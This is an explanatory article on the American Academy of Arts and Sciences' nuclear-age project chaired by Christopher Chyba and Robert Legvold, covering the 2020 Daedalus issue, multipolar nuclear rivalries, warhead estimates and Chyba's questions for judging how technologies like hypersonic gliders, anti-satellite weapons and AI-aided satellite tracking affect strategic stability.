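# Christopher Chyba and Robert Legvold's American Academy project on the new nuclear age

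## The project, its two chairs and its contributors

"Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age" was a research project of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It examined how a nuclear war might begin in a world of nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) and what governments could do to make one less likely. Christopher Chyba, an astrophysicist and arms control specialist at Princeton University, and Robert Legvold, a scholar of Russian foreign policy at Columbia University, chaired its first phase. They also edited that phase's main product, the Spring 2020 issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*.

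The project grew out of a worry that the rules and habits of the Cold War nuclear order had worn away. *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' summary of the work, attributes this to new nuclear states, weaker international institutions, non-nuclear weapons with strategic effects and a return to great power competition. The organisers consulted experts and policymakers in Chicago, New York, Cambridge and Washington, and contributors met State Department and Pentagon officials to learn those officials' main concerns.

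Accounts of the project's dates don't quite match. *U.S. and Russian Nuclear Concepts, Past and Present*, the project's first paper, by Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov, puts the start in the fall of 2016, and *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, also counts from 2016. In his curriculum vitae, Chyba (2020) listed himself as co-chair from 2017 "to present", while his university web page gives his term as two years. Probably the Academy began the project in 2016 and Chyba became co-chair the year after, but a two-year term is hard to reconcile with his August 2020 CV, which still lists the post as current.

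The first phase dealt with the United States, Russia and China. Scott Sagan of Stanford and Vipin Narang, then at MIT, chaired the second, which covered newer nuclear states such as North Korea and possible future ones such as Iran. Narang and Sagan edited the book that resulted from it, *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Deterrence and New Nuclear States* listed among its themes social media in crises and the question of when a state "becomes" a nuclear weapons state.

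The Academy had run a similar effort before. In 1959 the strategists Donald Brennan, Thomas Schelling and Henry Kissinger, among others, met there to rethink relations between the two superpowers, and in the fall of 1960 *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. President Kennedy later called that issue the "Bible" on the subject, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control Projects*. The 1960 issue dealt with one rivalry when arms control was a young idea, whereas by 2020 there were several rivalries and the treaties were failing.

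### The chairs

Legvold spent his career studying the Soviet Union and its successor states. He taught at Tufts University, ran the Soviet studies project at the Council on Foreign Relations for six years and moved to Columbia in 1984. According to Columbia University's *Robert Legvold*, he directed the university's Harriman Institute from 1986 to 1992, the years in which the Soviet Union collapsed. He had already led an Academy project on US policy toward Russia from 2008 to 2010. His book *Return to Cold War* came out in 2016, as the nuclear project was starting.

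Chyba earned a doctorate in astronomy at Cornell under Carl Sagan, and much of his scientific work concerns comets, the origin of life and the icy moons of the outer planets. He served on the staffs of the National Security Council and the White House science office from 1993 to 1995, and on President Obama's council of science advisers from 2009 to 2017. Princeton University's *Christopher F. Chyba* also lists a second period in the White House science office, in its national security division, from January 2023 to January 2025. Most of his earlier White House work was not on nuclear issues. His National Security Council post covered international environmental affairs, and on Obama's council he co-chaired groups on antibiotic resistance and biodefence. His nuclear background comes from co-directing Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, sitting for a decade on the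 National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee, and editing a 2006 book on US nuclear weapons policy with George Bunn.

### The research papers of 2018 and 2019

A working group of 23 specialists supported the chairs. All of them worked at American institutions, although the project was about how three governments misread one another. The project published three research papers and a workshop report before the *Daedalus* issue.

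The first paper, from February 2018, looked back at the assumptions behind each superpower's nuclear policy. Brooks, a former ambassador and nuclear weapons official, introduced essays by the historian Francis Gavin and the Russian arms control expert Alexei Arbatov. In *Beyond Deterrence*, Gavin asked how well deterrence theory had ever described what American governments did with their weapons.

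*Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* followed in April 2018. Nina Tannenwald argued that shared norms against using nuclear weapons were decaying. James Acton attributed the growing danger to hardware and military doctrine, such as plans for conventional strikes on command centres or early-warning satellites that also serve nuclear forces. Tannenwald wanted nuclear states to recommit to deterrence and also wanted a frank debate about whether deterrence is moral. Jane Vaynman, who introduced the two essays, pointed out that a successful recommitment could make it harder to argue for eventual disarmament.

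*Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, published in January 2019, set nuclear weapons within wider world politics. Steven Miller divided the history into three periods: unmanaged competition until 1970, managed rivalry until 2000, and erosion since. Legvold wrote about the difficulty of managing a nuclear order with many unequal members, and the British historian Lawrence Freedman wrote about how the nuclear order depends on the political one. The paper also added artificial intelligence to the project's published list of worrying technologies, which in April 2018 had included cyber operations, space, bioweapons, missile defence and non-nuclear strategic weapons.

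Legvold's workshop report, *Contemplating Strategic Stability in a New Multipolar Nuclear World*, came out in August 2019. It drew on discussions among a small group of senior experts, but he presented it as his own exploration rather than their consensus.

### The Daedalus issue

Chyba and Legvold (2020) write in their conclusion, *Strategic Stability & Nuclear War*, that three concerns gave rise to the issue: nuclear relationships were growing more tangled, arms control between Washington and Moscow had nearly collapsed, and new technologies looked likely to make matters worse. The contributors met first for a planning session and again for a conference where they reviewed one another's drafts. In their introduction, *The Search for Strategic Stability in a New Nuclear Era*, Legvold and Chyba (2020) described authors raising questions and "wrestling with areas of disagreement". Much of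 that disagreement remains in the published essays, especially among the three on Russian, Chinese and American thinking. *Daedalus* publishes by invitation and the views are each author's own, so the issue does not represent the Academy's position.

It has fourteen pieces, including the editors' introduction and conclusion. The first part, from Miller to Roberts in the table below, covers the great powers. The second, from Brooks to Cameron, covers arms control. The third covers technology, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and ways of managing without formal treaties. The posts come from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences press release *Meeting the Challenges of a New Nuclear Age*.

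| Contributor | Post in 2020 | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Steven E. Miller | Harvard University | What changes when several nuclear rivalries overlap? |
| Anya Loukianova Fink and Olga Oliker | Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (Fink); International Crisis Group and Johns Hopkins (Oliker) | What do Russian planners think nuclear weapons are for, and what do they fear from the US? |
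| Li Bin | Tsinghua University | How does renewed nuclear competition look from China? |
| Brad Roberts | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Can the US reduce nuclear risk further without weakening deterrence? |
| Linton F. Brooks | Former US ambassador | What could Washington and Moscow do if New START, the treaty capping their deployed strategic warheads, ended? |
| Jon Brook Wolfsthal | Global Zero; Nuclear Crisis Group | What is arms control good for? |
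| James Cameron | King's College London; University of Oslo | Why did Cold War leaders really pursue arms control? |
| James M. Acton | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | How could cyber operations lead to a nuclear war nobody wanted? |
| Christopher F. Chyba | Princeton University | How can one tell whether a new technology makes nuclear war more likely? |
| Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich | Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (Müller); University of Duisburg-Essen (Wunderlich); both also Peace Research Center Prague | What can a ban treaty achieve without the states that have the weapons? |
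| James Timbie | Stanford University | What can nuclear states do short of treaties? |
| Nina Tannenwald | Brown University | Which norms of restraint could stand in for arms control? |

The editors acknowledged that they concentrated on the United States, Russia and China, gave domestic politics little room and did not try to cover every region. They called the three-country focus a practical place to begin, but admitted that it risked neglecting the many states without nuclear weapons that find the stand-off troubling. They did not mention that nobody at a Russian institution wrote about Russia, although Li Bin wrote about China from Beijing.

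In their study in the *Texas National Security Review*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) adopted the definition of a new technology that Chyba gave in the issue.

### Deterrence and strategic stability

The contributors share a vocabulary that dates from the 1950s and rests on a few physical facts. Chyba and Legvold cite estimates that an American submarine can land a 455-kiloton warhead, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, within a football field's length of a target over 6,000 miles away. From a closer position, the flight might take only six to ten minutes. No existing missile defence can stop more than a small number of such warheads.

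Since governments can't block an attack, they try to discourage it. Deterrence means persuading an adversary that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. With nuclear weapons, the threatened loss usually comes from retaliation, and the threat works only if the victim could still retaliate after being hit. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, the opening nuclear attack, from a second strike, the retaliation with whatever weapons survive. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike and retaliate, a full-scale war would have destroyed both countries whoever fired first. This is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

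Counterforce, the capability and strategy of destroying an opponent's nuclear weapons before they are used, works against that arrangement. A state that fears losing its weapons this way has reasons to build more of them, or to plan on launching them at the first warning of attack. Planning to launch on warning is especially dangerous because warnings can be false.

Strategic stability is the name for the condition everyone says they want, and people mean different things by it. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, acknowledged that the term has no single agreed definition and stated his own, which has two parts:

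- **Crisis stability** is a condition in which states do not escalate to nuclear use even in a crisis, whether by choice, error or accident.
- **Arms race stability** is a condition in which states have reason to avoid build-ups that provoke counter-build-ups and weaken crisis stability.

The first part requires more than MAD can provide. Fear of retaliation may restrain a leader who is considering a deliberate attack, but it offers much less protection against a leader who wrongly believes that missiles are already on the way, or against a breakdown in the chain of command. Chyba and Legvold conceded that a posture built on deterrence carries some risk of mistaken nuclear war, perhaps small, that nobody can eliminate or easily measure.

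Older definitions of strategic stability were narrower. Legvold traced the concept to Schelling, Bernard Brodie and Albert Wohlstetter, for whom it meant a nuclear stalemate resting on secure second-strike forces. According to Trenin's *Strategic Stability in the Changing World* (2019), the two superpowers adopted a similar definition in 1990, the absence of incentives to launch a first nuclear strike. In the Academy's discussions, some participants wanted to keep that core idea. Others preferred looser definitions, such as being on a path where nuclear risks are receding, or restraint from any first blow, conventional or nuclear, that could set off escalation. Legvold objected that the looser definitions fit every case and leave open what anyone should do. Late in life, Schelling doubted that one could count the meanings the term had acquired.

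In its broadest sense, stability means an environment in which states are not tempted to go to war at all, with or without nuclear weapons. Chyba set this sense aside, which keeps his analysis manageable. But it also means that a weapon that made conventional war more attractive would count as destabilising only to the extent that the war might turn nuclear or the weapon might set off an arms race. Someone who wants to prevent great power war of any kind could accept everything Chyba says about a technology and still think he had left out the main problem.

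His example of multiple warheads illustrates the narrower definition. During the Cold War both superpowers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The Russian SS-19, for example, carries six warheads and sits in a silo whose location the other side knows. An attacker who uses two accurate warheads on the silo destroys six, whereas the same attack on a single-warhead missile would use two to destroy one. Striking first therefore gives an advantage against the SS-19, and its owner, knowing this, may feel pressure in a crisis to fire the missile before losing it.

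Chyba argued that the effect of a technology depends heavily on where and how a state deploys it. Putting the same kind of missile on a submarine that nobody can find removes most of the temptation to attack it, because an adversary has no known target. He did not claim that submarines make multiple warheads harmless. Multiple warheads still increase the number that could arrive in a surprise attack, and an adversary may fear that.

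## The claim that nuclear danger is now multipolar

Legvold and Chyba open the *Daedalus* issue by claiming that nuclear dangers in 2020 were at least as great as during the Cold War, and that most people had not noticed how many ways a nuclear war could now start. They offer no measurement of the danger. Their case rests on five changes since the time when two superpowers dominated the nuclear world:

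1. More pairs of nuclear states are rivals. India and Pakistan, India and China, and the United States and China have joined the original American-Russian pair, and the editors expected the United States and North Korea to follow.
2. New technology has mixed effects. A small, accurate nuclear warhead makes a threat more believable because a leader might really use it, and for the same reason it could make nuclear war more likely.
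3. Cold War concepts fit badly. Some governments are again planning limited nuclear strikes, while others with small arsenals wonder whether they need counterforce weapons or a plan to launch while under attack.
4. Norms of restraint are weakening. India has attached exceptions to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and China has been weighing whether it can afford to keep its own.
5. The old dangers remain, in more places. Washington and Moscow spent fifty years negotiating and learned something of how the other side thought. No other pair of rivals has anything comparable.

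The extra rivalries, and the spread of old dangers to them, make this an argument about multipolarity. Two superpowers alone can build small warheads and plan limited strikes. During the Cold War, NATO deployed thousands of nuclear artillery shells and land mines.

According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), 42 countries are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence, while a growing majority of states reject the weapons altogether. The norm against nuclear weapons is therefore weakening only among the countries that have them or rely on an ally's, and is strengthening among the rest.

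### Counting warheads and rivalries

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 possible pairs, but most of those pairs have no quarrel that could turn nuclear. The editors name five rivalries, one of which they only expected, among six states: the United States and Russia, the United States and China, the United States and North Korea, China and India, and India and Pakistan. They group Britain and France with their ally, the United States, and describe Israel's arsenal as recessed and opaque.

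Warhead numbers make the world look even less multipolar. In his 2019 paper, Legvold put the world total at about 13,800, of which the United States and Russia held 12,685, or 92 percent. The table compares estimates for 2019 with those for the start of 2026. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences printed the 2019 estimates inside the issue's cover. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, provides the 2026 estimates. Both columns include retired warheads that are still intact.

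| State | 2019 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,500 | 5,420 |
| United States | 6,185 | 5,042 |
| China | 290 | 620 |
| France | 300 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 215 | 225 |
| India | 140 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 150 | 170 |
| Israel | 80 | 90 |
| North Korea | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 13,890 | 12,187 |
| US and Russian share | 91% | 86% |

The US and Russian arsenals shrank by about 2,200 warheads, mostly because the two countries were dismantling weapons they had already retired. The other seven arsenals grew by 520 warheads, 330 of them China's. France's apparent growth is an accounting effect, since its 2026 figure includes up to 80 retired warheads. The remaining five countries together added about 120 warheads in seven years, though the estimates for most of them are rough. But the number of usable warheads worldwide is rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*,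 put it at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

Two countries, then, still hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, and a third is expanding its arsenal quickly. But the size of an arsenal is a poor guide to where a war might start, and even a small one can do enormous harm. Legvold wrote that India and Pakistan had fewer than 300 warheads between them in 2019. If they used most of these, he wrote, fallout could reach Australia, and soot in the stratosphere could ruin harvests and starve millions in Asia and beyond. He added that scientists dispute the climate effects.

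Most of the experts whose discussions Legvold drew on doubted that one definition of strategic stability could cover all the rivalries, and preferred to ask how each pair of rivals might stumble into war. Pakistan appears ready to use battlefield nuclear weapons against an invading Indian army, and India says it would answer any nuclear use with massive retaliation, so a border war could turn nuclear very quickly. Between the United States and China, the more likely route to nuclear war is a conventional fight over Taiwan in which one side destroys radars or command posts that also serve the other's nuclear forces.

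In North Korea, the danger may come from bad information. Miller (2020), in *A Nuclear World Transformed*, described a state with crude early-warning systems, subordinates too frightened to report mistakes, and a doctrine of striking first if attack seems imminent. He thought regional rivalries such as these were even more likely than great-power rivalries to lead to nuclear use.

### How one rivalry moves another

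Miller's essay gives two examples of how these rivalries are linked. If they were separate, "multipolar" would mean only that the world had several two-sided problems at once.

One chain of reactions starts with American missile defence. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that limited such defences, and has since said that its interceptors are meant to counter small arsenals like North Korea's. It has also placed a regional defence system, THAAD, in South Korea. China objects to the system's radar, which Li Bin, the Chinese contributor to the issue, argued in 2016 could gather data on Chinese warheads that the United States couldn't get elsewhere. China has relied on a few missiles surviving an attack and getting through, so even a modest defence could matter, and the obvious remedy is to build more missiles. India, which plans against China as well as Pakistan, would then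 adjust its own forces, and Pakistan would adjust to India.

Miller said the later steps would follow if China responded vigorously. Events since 2020 fit that sequence. China's arsenal has more than doubled, and India's programme concentrates increasingly on weapons that can reach all of China, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI also reports that American advocates of nuclear weapons want to deploy more warheads in response to China, which brings the sequence back to its starting point. None of this proves that each step caused the next. India and Pakistan have their own reasons to build, and Pakistan's estimated total has risen by only 20 warheads.

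The other example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which barred Washington and Moscow from having land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China never signed it and built many such missiles, threatening American ships and allies in the western Pacific. Washington had long accused Moscow of cheating, and gave that as its immediate reason for leaving in August 2019. But the American defence secretary said at once that he wanted ground-based missiles in Asia as soon as possible. Russia, which is within range of the Chinese missiles, also left the treaty.

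Russia's violations might have been enough to end the treaty even without concerns about China. Better evidence for Miller's reading comes from the Russian side. In *Russia's Nuclear Weapons in a Multipolar World*, Fink and Oliker (2020) note that Russian complaints about the treaty centred on countries it did not bind, such as China, and that Moscow reportedly proposed a joint withdrawal as early as 2007.

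In their conclusion, Chyba and Legvold use both examples to argue that tangled rivalries, the collapse of arms control and new technology "may reinforce one another in powerful ways". In the missile defence case, the end of a treaty removed limits on a technology, which gave a third country a reason to build up its forces. In the missile treaty case, a third country's build-up helped to end an agreement, and its end could bring back missiles that leave little warning time. Fink and Oliker cite two Russian analysts, Sergey Rogov and Viktor Esin, who argued that American missiles of this kind in Europe would force Russia to plan on striking first.

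The word "may" is justified because the evidence is mixed. Russia has since used its intermediate-range Oreshnik missile against Ukraine with conventional warheads, and has begun building a base for it in Belarus. Yet SIPRI found the American and Russian stockpiles roughly stable in 2025, and the large rise in Russian short-range nuclear weapons that Washington predicted in 2020 has not happened. SIPRI does expect both countries to deploy more warheads in the coming years, now that New START has expired.

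### Moscow, Beijing and Washington

In the issue's three national essays, the main disagreement is about who is threatening whom.

Fink and Oliker describe a Russian leadership that sees its arsenal mainly as protection against the United States. Russian planners watched the United States use air power in Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999 and concluded that Russia might face a similar campaign. They know that conventional missiles could not quickly destroy Russia's nuclear forces, but they worry that such a campaign would damage radars, warning systems and command posts, and that American defences would intercept whatever Russia managed to fire back.

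Roberts (2020), in *On Adapting Nuclear Deterrence to Reduce Nuclear Risk*, sees Russia as an aggressor. Roberts, who directed the Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy, argues that after the Cold War Washington gave nuclear weapons a smaller role and invited others to do the same, but Russia and China declined. In his view, by the time Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Vladimir Putin had made nuclear threats central to coercing NATO and had made limited nuclear war central to his military strategy.

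The main issue between these two essays is whether Russia plans to "escalate to de-escalate", or use a few nuclear weapons early in a war so that the other side gives up. Fink and Oliker both say this is not Russia's formal doctrine. The 2000 version allowed nuclear use against a large conventional attack in situations "critical to national security", but the 2010 and 2014 versions require that the existence of the state be in jeopardy. Fink, who has read widely in Russian military journals, thinks the armed forces may still have options for limited nuclear use in regional wars. But Oliker thinks such use is possible only in very narrow conditions, such as an actual or expected attack on Russia itself.

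The risk of inadvertent escalation depends less on this dispute than one might expect. Even if Oliker is right that Russia would use nuclear weapons only to survive, NATO could strike Russian targets to show resolve in what it regarded as a regional war, and Moscow could see those strikes as the start of an attempt to destroy Russia.

Li (2020), in *The Revival of Nuclear Competition in an Altered Geopolitical Context*, blames this revival on misperception. He argues that expanding a country's power has become so expensive that the great powers are losing interest in it, but each still suspects the others and arms accordingly. He wants governments to explain their strategic aims to one another. His account of Chinese and American suspicion is plausible, but his argument was already doubtful for Russia after it annexed Crimea, and the war in Ukraine has made it much harder to defend.

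Roberts differs most clearly from many arms control advocates on alert levels. The United States and Russia keep many missiles ready to launch within minutes. Advocates of "de-alerting" want to lengthen that time so that a false alarm or a rogue officer could not start a war. Roberts gives three reasons why the Obama administration refused. Most officials did not think the risk of accidental or unauthorised launch was significant. Russia was unlikely to join, because more of its deterrent is on land and the change would affect it more. And in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, as the European powers raced to mobilise in August 1914. The administration chose instead to improve the advice and information a president would get.

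The fear of a race back to alert is a serious objection to de-alerting, particularly if one side could finish first. The judgment about accidents is less well supported, because Roberts offers no estimate of the risk. His test is whether a measure lowers nuclear danger on balance, and de-alerting could pass that test if false alarms are more dangerous than the officials believed.

### China's build-up

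Li wrote that there was "no chance" of China's nuclear force growing to the American or Russian level. The editors summarised him more strongly, as saying that China had neither the hope nor the intent to match either power. The issue listed 290 warheads for China, and the latest estimate is 620.

Taken literally, Li's prediction still holds. SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. But China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields in its north, and SIPRI thinks it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either country by about 2030. Li also wrote that China's nuclear policy and capability were "unchanged", which is now out of date on capability.

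Li's essay does offer an explanation for the growth. China's first leaders held that a handful of surviving warheads would deter anyone, whereas Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary of the 1960s, had wanted several hundred. Li conceded that the Chinese standard left no margin, because an enemy who expected only a few warheads in reply might hope to reduce that number to zero with a little more effort. Some American experts favour trying to limit the damage China could inflict. Li therefore argued that China needed "some redundancy". The Trump administration's planned Golden Dome missile defence, with an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, strengthens that argument.

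American officials have attributed Chinese policy to ambition. The Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy, which Miller quotes, said China wanted first to dominate the Indo-Pacific and then to displace the United States as the leading world power. The nuclear review of the same year expressed concern that Beijing might think it could gain from a limited use of its regional nuclear weapons. On this view, a larger arsenal would help China keep the United States out of a war in Asia.

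Both explanations predict more silos, so the new silos aren't evidence for one over the other. Roberts himself defends America's roughly 400 missile silos on the ground that an attacker would have to hit them all, and Chinese planners could make the same argument for theirs. Li suggests looking instead for a refusal to let rivals have more warheads, nuclear guarantees to allies, and plans that tie nuclear threats to conventional wars. China has far fewer warheads than its two rivals, and Li reported that it gave allies no nuclear guarantees and had a no-first-use policy that ruled out such threats. The redundancy argument will weaken, though, if China keeps expanding its arsenal once several hundred of its warheads could survive an attack.

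### Do more rivals mean more danger?

The Cold War is a demanding standard of comparison. Kristensen and colleagues estimate the 1986 peak at about 70,300 warheads, nearly six times today's total, and Chyba and Legvold acknowledge that misjudgments in the Cuban missile crisis almost led to nuclear war. More rivalries do not necessarily mean more danger than that. If each of five pairs had a 0.2 percent chance of nuclear war in a given year, and the chances were independent, the combined risk would be about 1 percent. A single pair with a 2 percent chance would be twice as dangerous. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so the editors' "at least as great" can only be a judgment.

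Nuclear weapons may also make rivals more careful. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in 1986 that nuclear deterrence was the real reason the superpowers had not fought each other. Chyba and Legvold think the weapons probably made the major powers more cautious, though they also cite a sceptic, Ward Wilson. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly made a similar case about South Asia in 2019, after a terrorist attack in Kashmir led to fighting between India and Pakistan. He argued that past crises showed escalation was not inevitable. Legvold accepted that both armies had been careful but called the pattern a "precarious fail-safe".

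The best reply to the optimists is that the rivalries are not independent, as Miller's examples show, and that caution about nuclear war may leave governments freer to fight smaller wars. SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before. Nuclear-armed states fought in at least four of them, although only India and Pakistan fought each other. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation in that conflict in May 2025, as Ganguly would have expected. But India also attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, so Pakistani commanders had to work out during the fighting whether India was targeting their nuclear weapons.

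## Chyba's method for judging new technologies

New technologies could make it even harder for commanders under attack to tell what an enemy is aiming at. In his essay in the *Daedalus* issue, Chyba offers a way to work out which technologies would do this, and under what conditions. Other writers had already surveyed the technologies one by one, so he listed questions that an analyst could ask about any of them.

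Much depends on how a technology is deployed, as with multiple warheads, so Chyba wanted analysts to answer the questions separately for each adversary. Britain's navy, for example, introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 but long treated carriers as scouts for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies recognised that carriers could change sea power, and their carriers upset the old naval order.

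Chyba calls a technology new if no military has yet overtly deployed it on a significant scale, so that most of its effects still lie ahead. America's existing defence against long-range missiles therefore falls outside his analysis, although a large expansion of it could have serious consequences. Cyber weapons qualify, despite their reported use against Iranian centrifuges, because nobody has seen what they could do in a major war. He looked twenty years ahead, and of the technologies he listed, only the detection of submarines by the antineutrinos from their reactors seemed too distant.

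Chyba groups his eleven questions under three headings, which he calls axes. In the first question, he uses "enabling technology" to mean one that affects many military uses but is not itself a weapon.

| Axis | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pace and diffusion | Is it a weapon or an enabling technology? | A hypersonic glide vehicle is a weapon; AI is an enabling technology |
| Pace and diffusion | Will it spread quickly to the other major nuclear powers? | Biotechnology will, because its cost is falling exponentially |
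| Pace and diffusion | Can a state make important advances without its adversaries noticing? | Yes for AI and cyber weapons; no for missile defences, which need visible tests |
| Pace and diffusion | Is it advancing too fast for governments to negotiate rules? | AI may be |
| Deterrence and defence | Could an attack with it do enough damage to provoke a nuclear response? | A biological attack might |
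| Deterrence and defence | Can the victim tell who attacked? | Usually with missiles, less reliably with cyber or biological attacks |
| Deterrence and defence | Could its use for spying or defence look like preparation for a first strike? | Hacking into an early-warning satellite could |
| Deterrence and defence | Can the target defend itself, and would the defence be stabilising? | Disease surveillance is; missile defence may deter North Korea but alarm China |
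| Crisis decisions | Does it improve a first strike so much that an adversary would launch sooner or with less thought? | Accurate missiles with multiple warheads |
| Crisis decisions | Does it change how much time leaders have, or how much they know? | Jamming warning satellites would leave them knowing less |
| Crisis decisions | Is a planned deployment prone to normal accidents? | AI control of nuclear weapons |

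The last question comes from Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. A normal accident is a serious failure to be expected in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and too fast for people to intervene. The usual safety measures may not prevent such failures and can even make them worse.

Trinkunas and Lin retell a case from Scott Sagan's history of nuclear near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear at the edge of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alert that spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had started. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The events were complex enough to produce a normal accident, but they unfolded slowly enough for someone to intervene.

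### Hypersonic gliders

A rocket launches a hypersonic glide vehicle, which then glides and manoeuvres to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. It can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Joshua Pollack, the editor of the *Nonproliferation Review*, had warned that the prospect of having less time to decide was pushing the Chinese military towards a higher state of alert. Chyba asked whether gliders would arrive sooner than the weapons America already had.

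Chyba used Li Bin's figure that a warhead from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away arrives in about 14 minutes. To arrive sooner from the same distance, a glider would have to average more than about 4.8 kilometres per second, or some 14 times the speed of sound. At only five times the speed of sound, it would take about 40 minutes. A glider from 10,000 kilometres away would have to average nearly 12 kilometres per second, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

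Warning time depends on when a weapon is detected as well as on its flight time. A glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars may detect it later. Chyba left military analysts to work out when gliders would reduce warning, but his comparison shows that speed alone is a weak reason for alarm.

A hypersonic glider's ability to manoeuvre is a better reason for concern than its speed. Dean Wilkening, a defence analyst at Johns Hopkins University, argued that nobody could be sure where a glider was heading until the last few minutes of its flight. China's leaders might see an American glider coming, fear for their nuclear forces and launch before it landed, even if the United States had aimed only at a conventional target. If Wilkening is right, keeping nuclear and conventional forces well apart would probably help more than limiting the speed of gliders.

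Chyba thought arms control for hypersonic gliders was technically possible, since rivals can observe the tests and development is fairly slow. But the major powers want conventionally armed versions, and a treaty would probably have to include more than two of those powers. Some hypersonic weapons may also no longer count as new under his definition, because Russia has used them in Ukraine.

### Anti-satellite weapons

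The United States relies on a small number of satellites to warn of both conventional and nuclear missile launches. Chyba borrows a scenario from James Acton in which China destroys some of these satellites during a conventional war so that its conventional missiles can get past American defences in East Asia. Washington might think China was blinding it before a nuclear attack.

A 2015 Pentagon paper described several ways to keep American forces fighting despite such attacks, including defending satellites, replacing them quickly and spreading their work among more of them. Chyba wanted planners to ask as well which measures would best keep a crisis from turning nuclear. Quick replacement does poorly by that test. A long-range missile reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, so a new warning satellite due in several hours would do little to reassure a president who had just lost one.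 A network that still works after losing a few satellites would do much more.

American practice has moved in that direction. Defense Magazine's *Surviving the First Strike* describes a military programme to put missile-warning and tracking sensors on many satellites, so that the system can keep working if some are lost. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) use SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites to illustrate how robust large networks can be. If 30,000 were in orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth.

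Russia and China have less reason to welcome the same robustness when the satellites carry cameras and radars, because a surveillance network that can survive an attack is hard for them to blind.

### Tracking mobile missiles with satellites and AI

Chyba's longest example is the combination of satellites and AI. No amount of concrete would protect a missile silo from warheads as accurate as America's, so Russia and China carry some of their intercontinental missiles on trucks. The trucks have little protection, but an attacker can't hit them without knowing where they are.

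To remove that safety, an attacker would need to watch the relevant roads almost continuously, including at night and through cloud, use AI to pick out the launchers in near real time, and hit them before they moved. Chyba expected this capability to become credible first against North Korea, which is much smaller than Russia or China. The US military was already working on it. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes rising spending on AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

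Chyba said only that the idea "may not be incredible" for Russia and China within twenty years, or by about 2040. In August 2019, about 2,100 satellites of all kinds were active, and SpaceX hoped to have more than 2,000 Starlinks in orbit by the mid-2020s. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) lists 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026, 11,177 of them Starlinks. Even without Starlink, the total is nearly three times the 2019 figure.

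But Starlink satellites do not photograph the ground, so surveillance has grown less than these totals suggest. Chyba cited more than 300 small satellites owned by the company Planet Labs, which now has about 200. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* (2026) reports a calculation by Igor Morić of Princeton that all commercial imaging satellites together could photograph every spot on Earth every few hours, but a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 120 kilometres in three hours. Government satellites add to the coverage, and Defense Magazine reports that America's spy-satellite agency had more than 200 in its new network by early 2026.

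Weather and darkness are harder for cameras to overcome. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that optical satellites can see land only about 30 percent of the time. They checked a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but until recently it cost too much. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office considered a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost at least $33 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, so a thousand of them would cost at most $10 billion, excluding launch. Each covers about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites would have, but Fetter and Sankaran think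 that hundreds or thousands could provide persistent coverage.

Acton (2020), writing in the *Daedalus* issue, thought this was unrealistic. He argued in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that no practical constellation of high-resolution satellites could watch one place continuously, because the best satellites are too expensive to buy in large numbers. Pictures every few hours still fall well short of continuous coverage. But cheap radar satellites have weakened his argument about cost, and about fourteen of Chyba's twenty years remain.

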